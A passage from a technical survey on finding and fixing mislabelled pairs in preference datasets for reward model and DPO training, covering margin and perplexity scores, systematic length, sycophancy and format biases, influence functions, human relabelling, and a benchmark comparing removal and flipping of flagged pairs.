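Flipping every label in a group reduces the number of errors only if more than half of those labels are wrong. Suppose a fifth of all labels in a dataset are wrong, and all the wrong ones are in the hardest 40% of pairs. Half the labels in that group are then wrong, and flipping them all leaves the same number of errors. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the hard pairs are not mostly mislabelled, but errors could still be far more common among them than elsewhere. Hard pairs also did more harm on UltraFeedback, which is known to contain wrong labels, than on this cleaner set.

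A more selective correction on UltraFeedback also gave little benefit. Using the ArmoRM reward model to choose which labels to flip raised the length-adjusted win rate of a Mistral 7B policy only from 15.1% to 15.4%, while training on the easiest half of the data raised it to 27.1%. The comparison depends on how many label errors ArmoRM found, but it suggests that discarding hard pairs helps for reasons beyond removing wrong labels.

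The strongest evidence that some low-scoring pairs are difficult rather than mislabelled comes from comparing models of different sizes. In experiments with Qwen 2.5 models, the best share of the data to train on rose from 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for the 14-billion-parameter one. A pair that a larger model can use was probably not mislabelled. But if the larger model also ranked the data, it may have placed the wrong labels in a smaller group at the end of the ranking, which would also raise the best share.

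Discarding hard pairs can remove useful skills. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the Mistral model scored 40.7% before preference training, 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after training on the easiest half of the pairs. Training on the easiest 60% instead gave 28.6%. Part of the drop came from correct answers in the wrong format, and the other three models lost at most about six points compared with ordinary DPO. Gao and colleagues tested the method only on DPO policies. Qi and colleagues included it in a comparison of explicit reward models, though they describe its selection rule differently. With the method's 10% selection from each of the four datasets, reward models were 0.4 to 1.8 points more accurate on RewardBench than those trained on random subsets, but less accurate than those trained on all the data.

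Too little training data can also make a correct label look suspicious. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) compares learning from original scores with learning from evenly spaced scores in the same order. The even spacing improved accuracy most on the closest pairs and when there were few examples. With little data, a small estimation error can reverse a close pair, and a scoring model trained on 2,000 pairs may make many such mistakes. Training it on more data should correct some of them.

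When two answers are equally good, a margin near zero is correct, and more data will not separate them. PLC-DPO, the method of Cho and colleagues, therefore gives ties their own state. A large margin on a tie is more worrying. If the two answers differ mainly in length, for instance, it suggests that the model is rewarding length. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) looks for tied pairs with large margins of either sign and trains on them to reduce the policy's reliance on such irrelevant features.

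### Scores that mean different things on different tasks

A low score can be strong evidence of a wrong label on one kind of prompt and weak evidence on another. *Task-Aware Preference Calibration for Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2026 conference paper, finds that perplexity differences track preference quality closely on factual prompts but only weakly on creative ones. An improbable answer to a question about the capital of France is usually wrong, but people may prefer a less predictable poem.

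The paper's method uses a small reference dataset to learn a separate slope and offset for each type of task, which convert the perplexity difference into confidence in the label. If the conversion is a logistic curve with no offset, a PPLDiff of +0.5 gives a confidence of 0.12 for a factual task with a slope of −4, so the label is strongly suspect. The same PPLDiff gives 0.44 for a creative task with a slope of −0.5, which is close to undecided. Separate curves therefore change the ranking of the labels, which a single curve for the whole dataset would not do. DPO policies based on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B improved most on creative and open-ended tasks.

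The reference-relative margin may reduce this problem, because both models assign low probability to an unusual poem and much of that effect cancels. The problem is unlikely to disappear entirely, because implicit rewards are so sensitive to wording. Comparing errors by task for both scores would show whether the margin helps, but the paper covers only perplexity.

Fluent but false text also makes scores less reliable on factual prompts. Li, Zhao and Zhang (2026) argue in *Aligner, Diagnose Thyself* that a single measure will misjudge some of this text. The low perplexity of a fluent invention makes a wrong label look correct if the invention is the chosen response, and can make a correct label look wrong if it is the rejected one. They combine PPLDiff with the DPO loss and the model's uncertainty about each token. A small additional model turns these three measures into a weight for each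 pair, and it learns by checking whether a trial update improves results on clean data.

The team tested this on Golden HH with 30% of labels flipped, using Llama-2-7B policies. Accuracy on test pairs was 84.7% with uncertainty alone, 88.4% with the loss alone, 95.8% with PPLDiff alone and 97.1% with all three. Combining them beat PPLDiff alone by 1.3 points, which is eight or nine pairs if the test set is the same 654 pairs that Kong and colleagues used. This supports combining measures, but flipped labels are a poor test of the argument about false text. Testing that argument would require pairs in which one response is known to be fluent and false.

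External reward models also do better on some tasks than others. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) scored five public preference datasets with one such model. The model agreed with only 70–80% of the labels in the four datasets that cover a mix of tasks. Agreement was higher on the fifth, which contains only code, perhaps because missing features and syntax errors are easy to see. The researchers suggest that some disagreements come from pairs of nearly identical responses, for which either label would be defensible.

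### Relabelling a sample from each score band

People can separate these explanations by relabelling a sample of pairs across the whole range of scores. The steps are:

1. Sort the pairs by margin and divide them into bands, keeping strongly negative margins apart from those near zero.
2. Draw about 100 random pairs from each band.
3. Show each pair to three raters, with the responses in random order and the original label and score hidden.
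4. Let the raters choose either response, call a tie or reject both, using the standard that the dataset was meant to record.

When raters judge pairs from a low-scoring band again, they will usually prefer the rejected response if most of the labels are flipped. If the pairs are close, they will split or call ties. If they mostly confirm the labels, the low scores come from the scoring model's errors, and a larger or better-trained model may give those pairs positive margins. Mathematics and code need raters who can check the answers, because a hurried rater may struggle with the same pairs as the model.

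The next table shows invented results for a dataset of 10,000 pairs, leaving out ties for simplicity.

| Margin | Pairs | Labels the raters reverse | Estimated wrong labels | Wrong if all are flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below −1 | 800 | 60% | 480 | 320 |
| −1 to 0 | 1,700 | 25% | 425 | 1,275 |
| 0 to 1 | 3,500 | 8% | 280 | 3,220 |
| Above 1 | 4,000 | 2% | 80 | 3,920 |

The total is 1,265 wrong labels, or about 13%. Flipping the lowest band would remove 160 errors, but flipping every negative margin would add 690. With 100 pairs checked per band, the 60% estimate has a standard error of about five points, so a developer might check more pairs in the lowest band before flipping it.

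The highest band is also worth sampling, because wrong labels that match a bias the model has learned get high scores, though raters who share the bias will miss them too. If the dataset mixes tasks, each band should be split by task. A reversal rate of 25% could come from 45% on factual questions and 5% on creative ones, in which case only the factual labels would need a closer look.

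## Systematic label bias and label correctness

After ideal training, a label's margin is log(α / (1 − α)), where α is the share of similar pairs labelled the same way. The margin therefore doesn't depend on which response is better. If labellers follow a habit on more than half of the pairs of a given kind, a scoring model trained on their labels gives positive margins to labels that follow the habit and negative margins to labels that go against it.

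Random label flips usually stay in the minority on every kind of pair, but a systematic bias concentrates its errors on the pairs where it favors the worse response. Wrong labels can be the majority among those pairs even if they are rare in the dataset as a whole.

### A worked example with length bias

Suppose that labellers favour longer answers in a dataset of 10,000 pairs. In 6,000 pairs the better response is also the longer one, and 95% of the labels are right. In the other 4,000 the better response is shorter, and 70% of the labels wrongly pick the longer one. Assume that the scoring model fits these frequencies exactly and that the reference model is neutral between the two responses in every pair.

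Among the 6,000 pairs, the 5,700 correct labels get a margin of ln(0.95 / 0.05) = +2.94 and the 300 errors get −2.94, which are the correct signs. Among the 4,000, the margins have the wrong sign. The 2,800 biased errors get ln(0.7 / 0.3) = +0.85, and the 1,200 correct labels get −0.85.

A developer who removes every pair with a negative margin deletes 1,500 pairs, of which only 300, or 20%, have a wrong label. Deleting 1,500 pairs at random would remove more wrong labels on average, since 31% of all labels are wrong. Of the 8,500 labels that remain, 2,800 are wrong, so the error rate rises from 31% to 32.9%. Flipping the 1,500 labels instead would raise it to 40%, and every label would then favour the longer response.

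The detector's overall AUROC still looks respectable at 0.84 because the detector ranks the 5,700 correct labels at +2.94 as less suspicious than every error. Among the 4,000 pairs where the better response is shorter, it ranks every correct label as more suspicious than every wrong one, so the AUROC there is 0.

A threshold between +0.85 and +2.94 would flag all 3,100 errors along with 1,200 correct labels, a precision of 72%. Someone who had only the scores would have no reason to set it there, because a positive margin is usually taken to support the label.

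The inversion occurs only if the bias makes most of the labels on the 4,000 pairs wrong. If 30% were wrong, the errors would have a margin of −0.85 and the correct labels a margin of +0.85, so the sign would again separate them.

### The same pairs scored with a trusted model

Suppose the developer trains a second model on trusted labels that are right 95% of the time on both kinds of pair. If the developer uses it as the scoring model, with the neutral reference, every correct label scores +2.94 and every error scores −2.94.

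This trusted model could instead serve as the reference, in the hope that a better reference would give a better score. If both preference models started from the same neutral model and used the same β, the neutral model cancels out of the new score, which is the biased model's margin minus the trusted model's margin.

| Better response | Label | Pairs | Biased scorer, neutral reference | Trusted scorer, neutral reference | Biased scorer, trusted reference |
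|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | Correct | 5,700 | +2.94 | +2.94 | 0 |
| Longer | Wrong | 300 | −2.94 | −2.94 | 0 |
| Shorter | Correct | 1,200 | −0.85 | +2.94 | −3.79 |
| Shorter | Wrong | 2,800 | +0.85 | −2.94 | +3.79 |

The last column measures bias, not correctness. The biased errors get the highest scores, and the correct labels that avoid the bias get the lowest. The 300 other errors score 0, as do 5,700 correct labels, because the two models agree on those pairs. Anyone who read the column as an ordinary margin would keep the biased errors and discard the correct labels with the lowest scores.

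Swapping the two models reverses the signs of the scores. With the trusted model as scorer and the biased model as reference, the biased errors score −3.79 and the AUROC is 0.96, but the 300 other errors still score 0. The trusted scorer with a neutral reference detects both groups of errors. A reference with the same bias as the scorer would not help, because in this example it would cancel everything the scorer had learned.

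The difference between a biased and a trusted model is more useful for identifying the bias. A developer who reads the 50 pairs with the highest scores in the last column would soon notice that the chosen response is always the longer one.

### Planted bias in reward model data

In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) planted biased labels in HH-RLHF and compared ways of finding them. For length bias, they marked the longer response as chosen in 20% of 15,000 pairs, which flipped 984 labels (6.56% of the total). For sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them whatever the facts, they had two language models rate each response and flipped 4.17% of the labels to favour the more sycophantic one. They then trained an explicit reward model on each dataset, starting from Llama-3-8B.

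Their own method uses influence functions, which estimate how the loss on a trusted set would change if one training pair counted slightly more:

influence = −(gradient on trusted set) · H⁻¹ · (gradient on the pair),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Leaving H aside, the influence is positive when the two gradients point in opposite directions, so that a step towards fitting the pair makes the model worse on the trusted set. A high positive influence marks a label as suspect.

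The margin depends on whether the model agrees with a label. Influence depends on how training on that label changes other predictions, so it can flag a biased label even when the model agrees with it. The influence signal weakens as the model grows more confident in the label, because the pair's gradient is scaled by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the labeled preference.

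Self-confidence, the probability p that the reward model assigns to the label, is the score most similar to the margin in this comparison. It ranks pairs in the same order as the reward gap but does not subtract a reference. Entropy measures how undecided the model is, regardless of which response the label favours. Two other detectors measure how far a pair's internal representation is from those of the trusted pairs. The table gives each detector's AUROC.

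| Detector | Length bias | Sycophancy bias |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Self-confidence | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Entropy | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Mahalanobis distance to trusted pairs | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| Nearest trusted neighbours | 0.582 | 0.533 |

When self-confidence is set to catch 80% of the labels flipped to introduce length bias, it also wrongly flags 64% of the other labels. Influence functions wrongly flag 34% at the same catch rate, but only about one in seven of the labels they flag was deliberately flipped.

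The weak result for self-confidence fits the argument about learned bias but doesn't clearly support it. If the team chose the 20% of pairs at random, they flipped only about a fifth of the labels that had favoured a shorter response. Most of those labels would still have favoured the shorter response, so in theory the flipped pairs should still have had negative reward gaps.

Memorisation may explain part of the result, since the model trained for four epochs on the labels it then scored. The model also ranked only 49.9% of validation pairs correctly when the chosen response was the shorter one and 44.9% when it was the longer one, so its confidence could not have been much evidence of whether any label was correct.

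Response length alone also helps find these flips. Based on the published counts, a rule that flags every pair whose chosen response is longer would have an AUROC of roughly 0.64 to 0.70. This is higher than the AUROC of self-confidence, and the rule needs no model. Influence functions do better than the rule, so they must detect more than length.

Their success depends heavily on the trusted set. For length bias, Min and colleagues used validation pairs from HH-RLHF in which the chosen response was the shorter one. When they used pairs with longer chosen responses, the AUROC fell to 0.202, far below chance. It was 0.620 with short chosen responses from another dataset, HelpSteer2. The set's size mattered less, and about 50 well-matched pairs were enough.

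The team also applied the method to the original HH-RLHF labels. Four annotators, two of whom co-wrote the study, judged the 100 most suspicious pairs from the length experiment without seeing the labels. They disagreed with 47 labels, agreed with 38 and called 15 pairs ties. In a random sample of 100 pairs, they disagreed with 13 labels. For sycophancy, they disagreed with 55 labels among the suspicious pairs and 33 in the random sample. The method therefore finds real errors, but more than a third of the labels it flagged were correct in both cases.

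Flipping suspicious labels can also overcorrect a bias. In the length experiment, the team flipped the most suspicious labels, 1.5 times as many as they had planted, and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on pairs with short chosen responses rose from 49.9% to 64.1%, above the 58.5% of a model trained on the original labels. But accuracy on pairs with long chosen responses fell from 44.9% to 38.1%, below that model's 41.8%, so at least part of the gain came from a new preference for short answers.

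### Reward models before and after training on a dataset

A reference-relative score compares a model after preference training with an earlier one. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison with two explicit reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant. The earlier model was trained on three datasets, and the later one on the same three plus HH-RLHF. Agreement with the HH-RLHF labels rose from 57% to 74%.

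The team also used GPT-4 Turbo to judge each response for helpfulness and harmlessness. Its judgments showed no difference between the two responses in 73% of pairs, so the agreement rates below must come from the remaining 27%.

| Reward model and label | Share of pairs | GPT-4 agrees with label |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed before, agrees after | 26% | 74% |
| Agreed before and after | 48% | 86% |
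| Disagreed before and after | 18% | 34% |
| Agreed before, disagrees after | 8% | 47% |

In the first row, training moved the reward gap from negative to positive, so a reference-relative reward gap (the gap after training minus the gap before) would support every label. GPT-4 disputes 26% of those it could decide. In the last row, the gap moved from positive to negative, so the score would flag every label, and GPT-4 disputes 53% of them. For the other two rows, the published figures don't give the direction of the change.

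If GPT-4 reached a decision equally often in all four groups, the table also allows a rough comparison of the two models as detectors. The earlier model disagreed with 44% of labels, and GPT-4 disputed about 42% of those. The later model disagreed with only 26%, and GPT-4 disputed 62% of those. But the later model flagged a smaller share of all the labels GPT-4 disputed, 55% compared with 63%. Training on the suspect labels made the flags more precise and also led the model to agree with some labels it had previously contradicted.

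GPT-4's judgements are a weak substitute for knowing which labels are correct. Revel and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 and the reward model share a standard of helpfulness that sometimes differs from the annotators'. The later model had also been trained on the labels it scored, so some of its new agreement with them may be memorisation.

The study also shows how subtraction can reverse a bias. It estimates each feature's effect on a response's reward, holding other features constant. The effect of harmlessness rose from −0.85 before training on HH-RLHF to +2.09 after, while the effect of eloquence fell from +1.40 to +0.81. Subtracting the earlier model's rewards from the trained model's leaves an effect of −0.59 for eloquence, so the resulting score would penalise eloquence even though both models reward it.

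Tone also affected the reward gap. When the team had a language model reword a random 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning, the later model's agreement with the labels dropped from 74% to 71%. The only significant changes were in how positive the text sounded. Making the chosen response less positive raised the odds of a new disagreement by about 13%. The effect is small, but a detector based on this model would flag some labels because of the responses' tone.

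### A format bias from a few hundred pairs

An overall error rate is a poor predictor of whether a model will learn a bias. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, removed all pairs containing bold text or lists from a version of UltraFeedback, then added a small number of pairs in which only the chosen response used bold text or a list. They trained explicit reward models on the mixtures and tested them on 200 pairs per format, whose two responses differed only in that format. An unbiased model would prefer the formatted response about half the time.

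| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Prefers bold text | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

At 0.70%, there were at most about 500 added pairs. So few were enough because, in every training pair that differed in format, the label favoured the formatted response. This made α equal to 1 for that feature, however small its share of the dataset. A model trained this way would tend to support a wrong label when the chosen response has the list, at least if the two responses are otherwise close.

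The added labels were arbitrary rather than wrong, since the two responses had the same content. The experiment therefore measures how easily a reward model picks up a bias, but does not show how many errors the bias would hide.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a reference-relative score. For each response, they computed log(π / π_ref), where π is Zephyr, a public DPO policy trained on UltraFeedback, and π_ref is the model before DPO. This implicit reward was higher for the version with exclamation marks in 72% of pairs and for the version with links in 58%. It was higher for the version with bold text in only 37.5% and for the version with emojis in 26.5%, and it was neutral on lists.

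The paper describes Zephyr's bias toward exclamation marks and links as consistent with its training data, but the paper's counts only partly support this. Links were more common in the preferred responses, but exclamation marks were slightly more common in the rejected ones. Bold text was also more common in the preferred responses, although Zephyr's reward was biased against it. Some of these biases may arise because implicit rewards are sensitive to particular tokens, and adding or removing a format changes the tokens. In that case, checking a dataset for features that are more common in preferred or rejected responses would not be enough to predict a margin's biases.

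Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found in *Alignment Tampering* that a DPO policy's implicit reward favoured a feature common among its chosen training responses in 74.4% of test pairs, close to the 76.9% for an explicit reward model trained on the same labels. This suggests that implicit rewards learn a consistent bias about as readily as explicit ones. But none of these four teams measured how many systematically biased wrong labels a reference-relative margin would find or miss, so it is still uncertain how closely real margins follow the worked example.

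### Recurring errors in a document dataset

The most thorough check of a confidence-based detector against systematic errors used scanned documents rather than preference data. The dataset, RVL-CDIP, contains 400,000 pages from tobacco litigation, sorted into 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) report that 10.5% of the labels were wrong, based on an inspection of every page by seven students over about two years.

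The errors cluster where the boundaries between categories are unclear, and the dataset's makers never published definitions of the categories. About 31% of the pages labelled as letters were mislabelled, and 84% of those that the reviewers could assign to another category were memos.

The researchers then ran confident learning, the method behind Cleanlab, on the 40,000 test pages. They used eleven kinds of model, all trained on the separate training pages with their original labels. The review had found 11.8% of the test labels wrong or unsure. Confident learning put that share at between 2.0% and 6.0%, depending on the model, and found only 10.5% to 22.8% of the bad labels. Between 40% and 57% of its flags were right.

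LayoutLMv3 agreed best with the original test labels but found the fewest label errors, although its flags were the most precise. It had learned the dataset's conventions more completely than the other models, including the wrong ones, so it contradicted fewer labels, correct or incorrect. For preference data, this is a reason not to choose a scoring model only by its accuracy on held-out labels from the same dataset.

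For example, the test set has 54 placeholder pages that contain the words "image not available" and fit none of the categories. Of these, 43 are labeled "advertisement" and 11 have other labels. All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for all 54. A detector that compares predictions with labels would therefore flag the 11 errors with other labels but miss the 43 pages wrongly labeled "advertisement".

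Scoring separate test pages did not prevent the problem, but about 35% of those pages had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data. A copy with the same wrong label would make a model more confident in that label. Preference datasets that reuse prompts or templates carry the same risk.

Classifying documents differs from comparing responses, and about half of the mislabeled documents in RVL-CDIP fit none of its categories. The detector also used a model's class probabilities without subtracting a reference model's. Subtracting a neutral reference model's probabilities would not have changed the pattern, because that model would not have learned the conventions that needed to be removed.

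### Trusted labels that conflict with the bias

The most direct remedy is to train the scoring model on trusted labels. The trusted set has to contain pairs where the bias and the correct answer disagree, because a biased and an unbiased model give the same result on all other pairs. In the worked example, 50 random pairs would include about 20 in which the shorter response is better. If such pairs made up only 5% of the dataset, the 50 would include two or three, too few to teach the model much.

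A developer who suspects a particular bias can collect more of these pairs on purpose. Min and colleagues did so by selecting existing labels that favoured the shorter response. In the worked example, 80% of such labels are right, compared with 67% of those that favour the longer one. But because the shorter response is chosen in every selected pair, a scoring model trained only on these pairs could learn that short answers are always better. The set therefore also needs checked pairs in which the longer response is better.

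The people who check the labels must not share the original annotators' bias. Giving them more time, or asking them to verify facts before choosing, could help. A language model used as a checker may also be biased. When Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on their matched pairs, it preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with emojis 86.75% of the time.

### Scoring models with different biases

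Another approach is to compare several scoring models, or have a committee of reward models vote, and look at the labels on which they disagree. This works when the models have different biases. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, most of them near the top of current rankings, and found both differences and shared faults.

The test for length bias used school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a short correct answer and a long correct answer of about 477 words. An unbiased model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often at either length. An older OpenAssistant model preferred the correct answer more often when it was long, while several newer models preferred it less often when it was long, apparently because their developers had worked to remove the old preference for long text. A committee with both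 kinds of model would disagree on many labels where length matters, and those labels would be good candidates for human review.

All five models preferred a confident wrong answer to the same answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer contained such a phrase, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. If annotators had correctly chosen a hedged answer over a confident false one, all the models might rank the two answers the other way, and their agreement would look like strong evidence that the label had been flipped. Models trained in the same way are especially likely to share faults, and three of the five came from one training pipeline.

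For simple biases such as length, a developer can test how much a single reward model's score depends on the biased feature. Fein and colleagues compared the model's internal representations of long and short correct answers, found the direction that separates them, and removed it before the model computed its reward. This reduced the length bias without a significant loss of accuracy, but sycophancy was hard to correct this way. If the removal changes the sign of the reward gap between two responses, their label would be worth checking by hand, though the team did not use the method to find label errors.

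Reducing one bias can leave another in place or even strengthen it. Zhang and colleagues tested a reward model that its developers had retrained to remove several known biases. It preferred bold text 77.5% of the time, down from 95.5% for the original model, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

A scoring model can also be too limited to learn a given bias. *From Constitutions to Control* describes reward models that add up scores on named criteria, such as accuracy or overstated certainty. The researchers flipped preference labels on job recommendations to favour gender stereotypes. As more labels were flipped, policies trained with ordinary reward models made more stereotyped recommendations, even about films, which were not part of the training. With the criteria-based rewards, the share of stereotyped recommendations hardly changed.

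The criteria could penalise treating men and women differently, but none represented which group benefited, so the model could hardly learn the stereotype. A scorer limited to such criteria should contradict more of the biased labels. But it can miss good reasons for a preference that its criteria leave out, and it can learn a bias that one of them expresses. When the researchers fitted the weights to preferences from the language model Gemma, sycophancy got a positive weight, although the written principles behind the preferences discouraged it. The researchers could correct the weight because it was visible.

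### Checks within groups

A developer without trusted labels can still compare scores within groups of similar pairs. In the worked example, the developer does not know in advance which response is better, but can group the pairs by whether the chosen response is the longer one. Among the 8,500 pairs where it is longer, correct labels score +2.94 and errors score +0.85. Among the 1,500 where it is shorter, correct labels score −0.85 and errors score −2.94. Errors score lower in both groups, so ranking each group separately gives an AUROC of 1 in each, even though the same biased model failed with a single threshold at zero.

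A reference model that has learned only the length bias has much the same effect. Labels favour the longer response in 85% of all pairs, so a model that uses only length would give that response a margin of ln(0.85 / 0.15) = 1.73. Subtracting this margin leaves correct labels with scores of +1.21 or +0.89 and errors with −1.21 or −0.89, depending on the kind of pair, so the sign now separates them completely.

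With real pairs, the subtraction can make a correct label look suspicious. Suppose a longer response is only slightly better, and 75% of labellers rightly choose it. Its label has a margin of 1.10, which the subtraction reduces to −0.63. The developer also has to specify which feature to correct for, because ranking long and short responses separately doesn't correct for a preference for flattery.

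Having people check a sample of labels from each group would show where to set the thresholds. In the example, raters who checked only the pairs with negative margins would find 20% of the labels wrong and might conclude that the dataset is in fair condition. If they also checked the pairs where the margin is positive and the chosen response is longer, they would find 33% wrong, and all of those wrong labels would have the lower of the two scores.

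All of these comparisons depend on labellers choosing the longer response less often when it was worse (70% of the time) than when it was better (95%). If they had chosen it 95% of the time regardless of quality, correct and wrong labels that favour it would both score +2.94. Grouping by length or changing the threshold could not then separate them, so the developer would need judgements from outside the dataset.

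## Removing and flipping flagged pairs before reward model training

Once a detector has flagged a pair, a developer can leave it alone, remove it, or flip its label. Removing or flipping pairs is worth the effort only if wrong labels do real harm to the reward model. Randomly flipped labels often reduce its accuracy less than one might expect.

### How much random flips harm a reward model

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, randomly flipped labels in four public datasets and trained explicit reward models on the altered data. They report that performance held up until they had flipped 30–40% of the labels. The table shows each model's test accuracy with 30% of labels flipped, as a share of its peak accuracy. LMSYS is a set of votes from a public chatbot arena.

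| Dataset | OPT-350M | TinyLlama-1B | Llama2-7B | Llama2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| LMSYS | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |

These percentages make the models look better than they are, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. A model that starts at 70% accuracy and keeps 90% of it ends at 63%, so it has lost about a third of its lead over guessing. If it kept only 78.9%, it would end at 55%.

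Confidence fell much more clearly than accuracy. As noise rose, the models' probabilities for the better response moved towards 0.5 but mostly stayed above it. This matches the formula for random flips, under which a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.66 when 30% of labels are flipped. On UltraFeedback, the average difference between the models' confidence and their accuracy shrank from 0.183 to 0.086, presumably because the models trained on the original labels were overconfident.

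A rough calculation suggests why accuracy is so robust to flipped labels. Flipping a share ε of labels shrinks the average signal per label by a factor of 1 − 2ε but leaves the random scatter almost unchanged. For close comparisons, N noisy labels are about as informative as N × (1 − 2ε)² clean ones. At 30% flips, 100,000 labels are about as informative as 16,000 clean ones, which is like halving the dataset between two and three times. Shen and colleagues found that accuracy grew most with data on PKU-SafeRLHF, by 2.4–4.7% per doubling, so the flips should reduce accuracy there by about 6–12%. Three of the four models lost 6–9%, and Llama2-7B lost 15%.

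By the same formula, cutting the error rate from 20% to 10% raises the effective number of those 100,000 labels from 36,000 to 64,000, which is less than double. For a developer with plenty of data and mostly random errors, cleaning may add only a few points of accuracy.

Later experiments mostly agree, with some important exceptions. In *Aligning to Illusions*, flipping 10% of HH-RLHF labels lowered the DeBERTa reward model's score by only 0.9 points. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced labels with random ones instead of flipping them, and RewardBench accuracy fell from 84.3% to 80.4% with a quarter of the labels replaced and to 75.7% with half replaced. A random label is sometimes right, so replacing half the labels does less damage than flipping half. In *PaTaRM* (2025), flipping half the labels reduced an ordinary reward model to chance, as expected.

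Flipping labels can reduce accuracy more when the dataset is cleaner. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) trained 3-billion-parameter Llama reward models on several datasets and tested them on RewardBench. With the filtered Skywork data, accuracy fell from 83.9% to 69.4% when 20% of the labels were flipped, and to 60.6% at 40%. With HH-RLHF, it fell only from 66.5% to 65.8% and 64.4%. The HH-RLHF models may seem robust partly because their accuracy was low to begin with.

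The effect of label errors also depends on which pairs are mislabeled. *Aligning to Illusions* compared flipping the 30% of pairs with the highest margins to flipping the 30% with the lowest. Flipping the high-margin pairs left the reward signal largely intact, while flipping the low-margin pairs nearly destroyed it. For DeBERTa, the high-margin flips changed the preferred response on 23% of test pairs, and the low-margin flips changed it on 40%. Detectors find flips most easily on high-margin pairs, so they may miss the flips that do the most damage.

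Accuracy on test pairs can also hide problems that appear when the reward model is used. The same study used reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and the model trained on unflipped labels judged the picks. The benefit of picking shrank as label noise rose and disappeared when 50% of labels were flipped. Yet every noisy model gave its own picks higher and higher scores, so a developer watching those scores would not have noticed a problem.

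### An ensemble that scored its own training data

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) made an early and influential attempt at cleaning preference data in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the pairs in a different order, and averaged the ten reward gaps (chosen minus rejected) for each pair. About 25% of pairs had a negative average, even though all ten models had trained on those labels. Other pairs averaged close to zero. In one pair with an average gap of 0.0027, a user asks for help with a running routine and both responses just ask what kind the user wants.

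Wang and colleagues then sorted the pairs by average gap, divided them into ten equal groups and trained a new reward model on each. On validation pairs, models trained on the lowest two groups did worse than guessing, and models trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. Models trained on the other six groups all did better than guessing, although the highest group did not produce the best model. After the team flipped the labels in the lowest two groups, models trained on those pairs also did better than guessing.

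That last result is less conclusive than it looks, because flipping labels that contradict the ensemble makes the data fit the pattern the ensemble learned, whether or not that pattern is correct. The same problem applies to the results of Deng and colleagues with strongly negative margins.

A comparison with GPT-4 gives better evidence. On validation pairs, GPT-4 agreed with 16.4% of the 500 labels with the lowest gaps, 54.4% of labels with gaps near zero and 95.6% of the 500 with the highest gaps. So most of the labels with the lowest gaps were probably wrong, at least by GPT-4's standard. But the ensemble had not trained on the validation pairs, and its precision may be lower on its own training data, where memorisation can hide errors.

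### A benchmark of thirteen cleaning methods

The broadest comparison so far is PrefCleanBench, by Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*. It covers 13 methods, several of which differ only in whether they remove the flagged pairs or flip them:

- GPT-4o rates both responses, and a pair is suspect if the rejected one gets the higher rating (removal and flipping).
- Eight models trained on the dataset itself score each pair, and those with the lowest average reward gaps are suspect (removal and flipping).
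- Six public reward models vote. A pair is suspect if all six prefer the rejected response, or in another version if more than half do (removal and flipping for each).
- Two methods ignore the labels and keep 6,000 prompts, chosen for complexity or for diversity.
- Three methods use perplexity with and without the prompt.

For each method and dataset, Yeh and Li fine-tuned Llama3-8B on the chosen responses and then trained it with DPO. They did not train an explicit reward model on the cleaned data, so the results only measure the policies. They used a separate reward model to score the policies' answers, and the average scores are below.

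| Method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o judge, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward gap, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote, flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
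| Majority vote, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
| Diverse prompts | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |
| Perplexity ratio, remove | 3.97 | 3.84 | 6.24 | 5.83 |
| Perplexity-ratio gap, remove | 5.82 | 3.99 | 7.11 | 6.75 |
| Perplexity-ratio gap, flip | 5.33 | 4.07 | 5.23 | 5.50 |

Removing flagged pairs beat flipping them in 16 of the 20 direct comparisons. Removal also beat no cleaning in 13 of 20 cases, while flipping did so in only three, one of them by a very small margin. Removal after a majority vote had the highest average reward on all four datasets.

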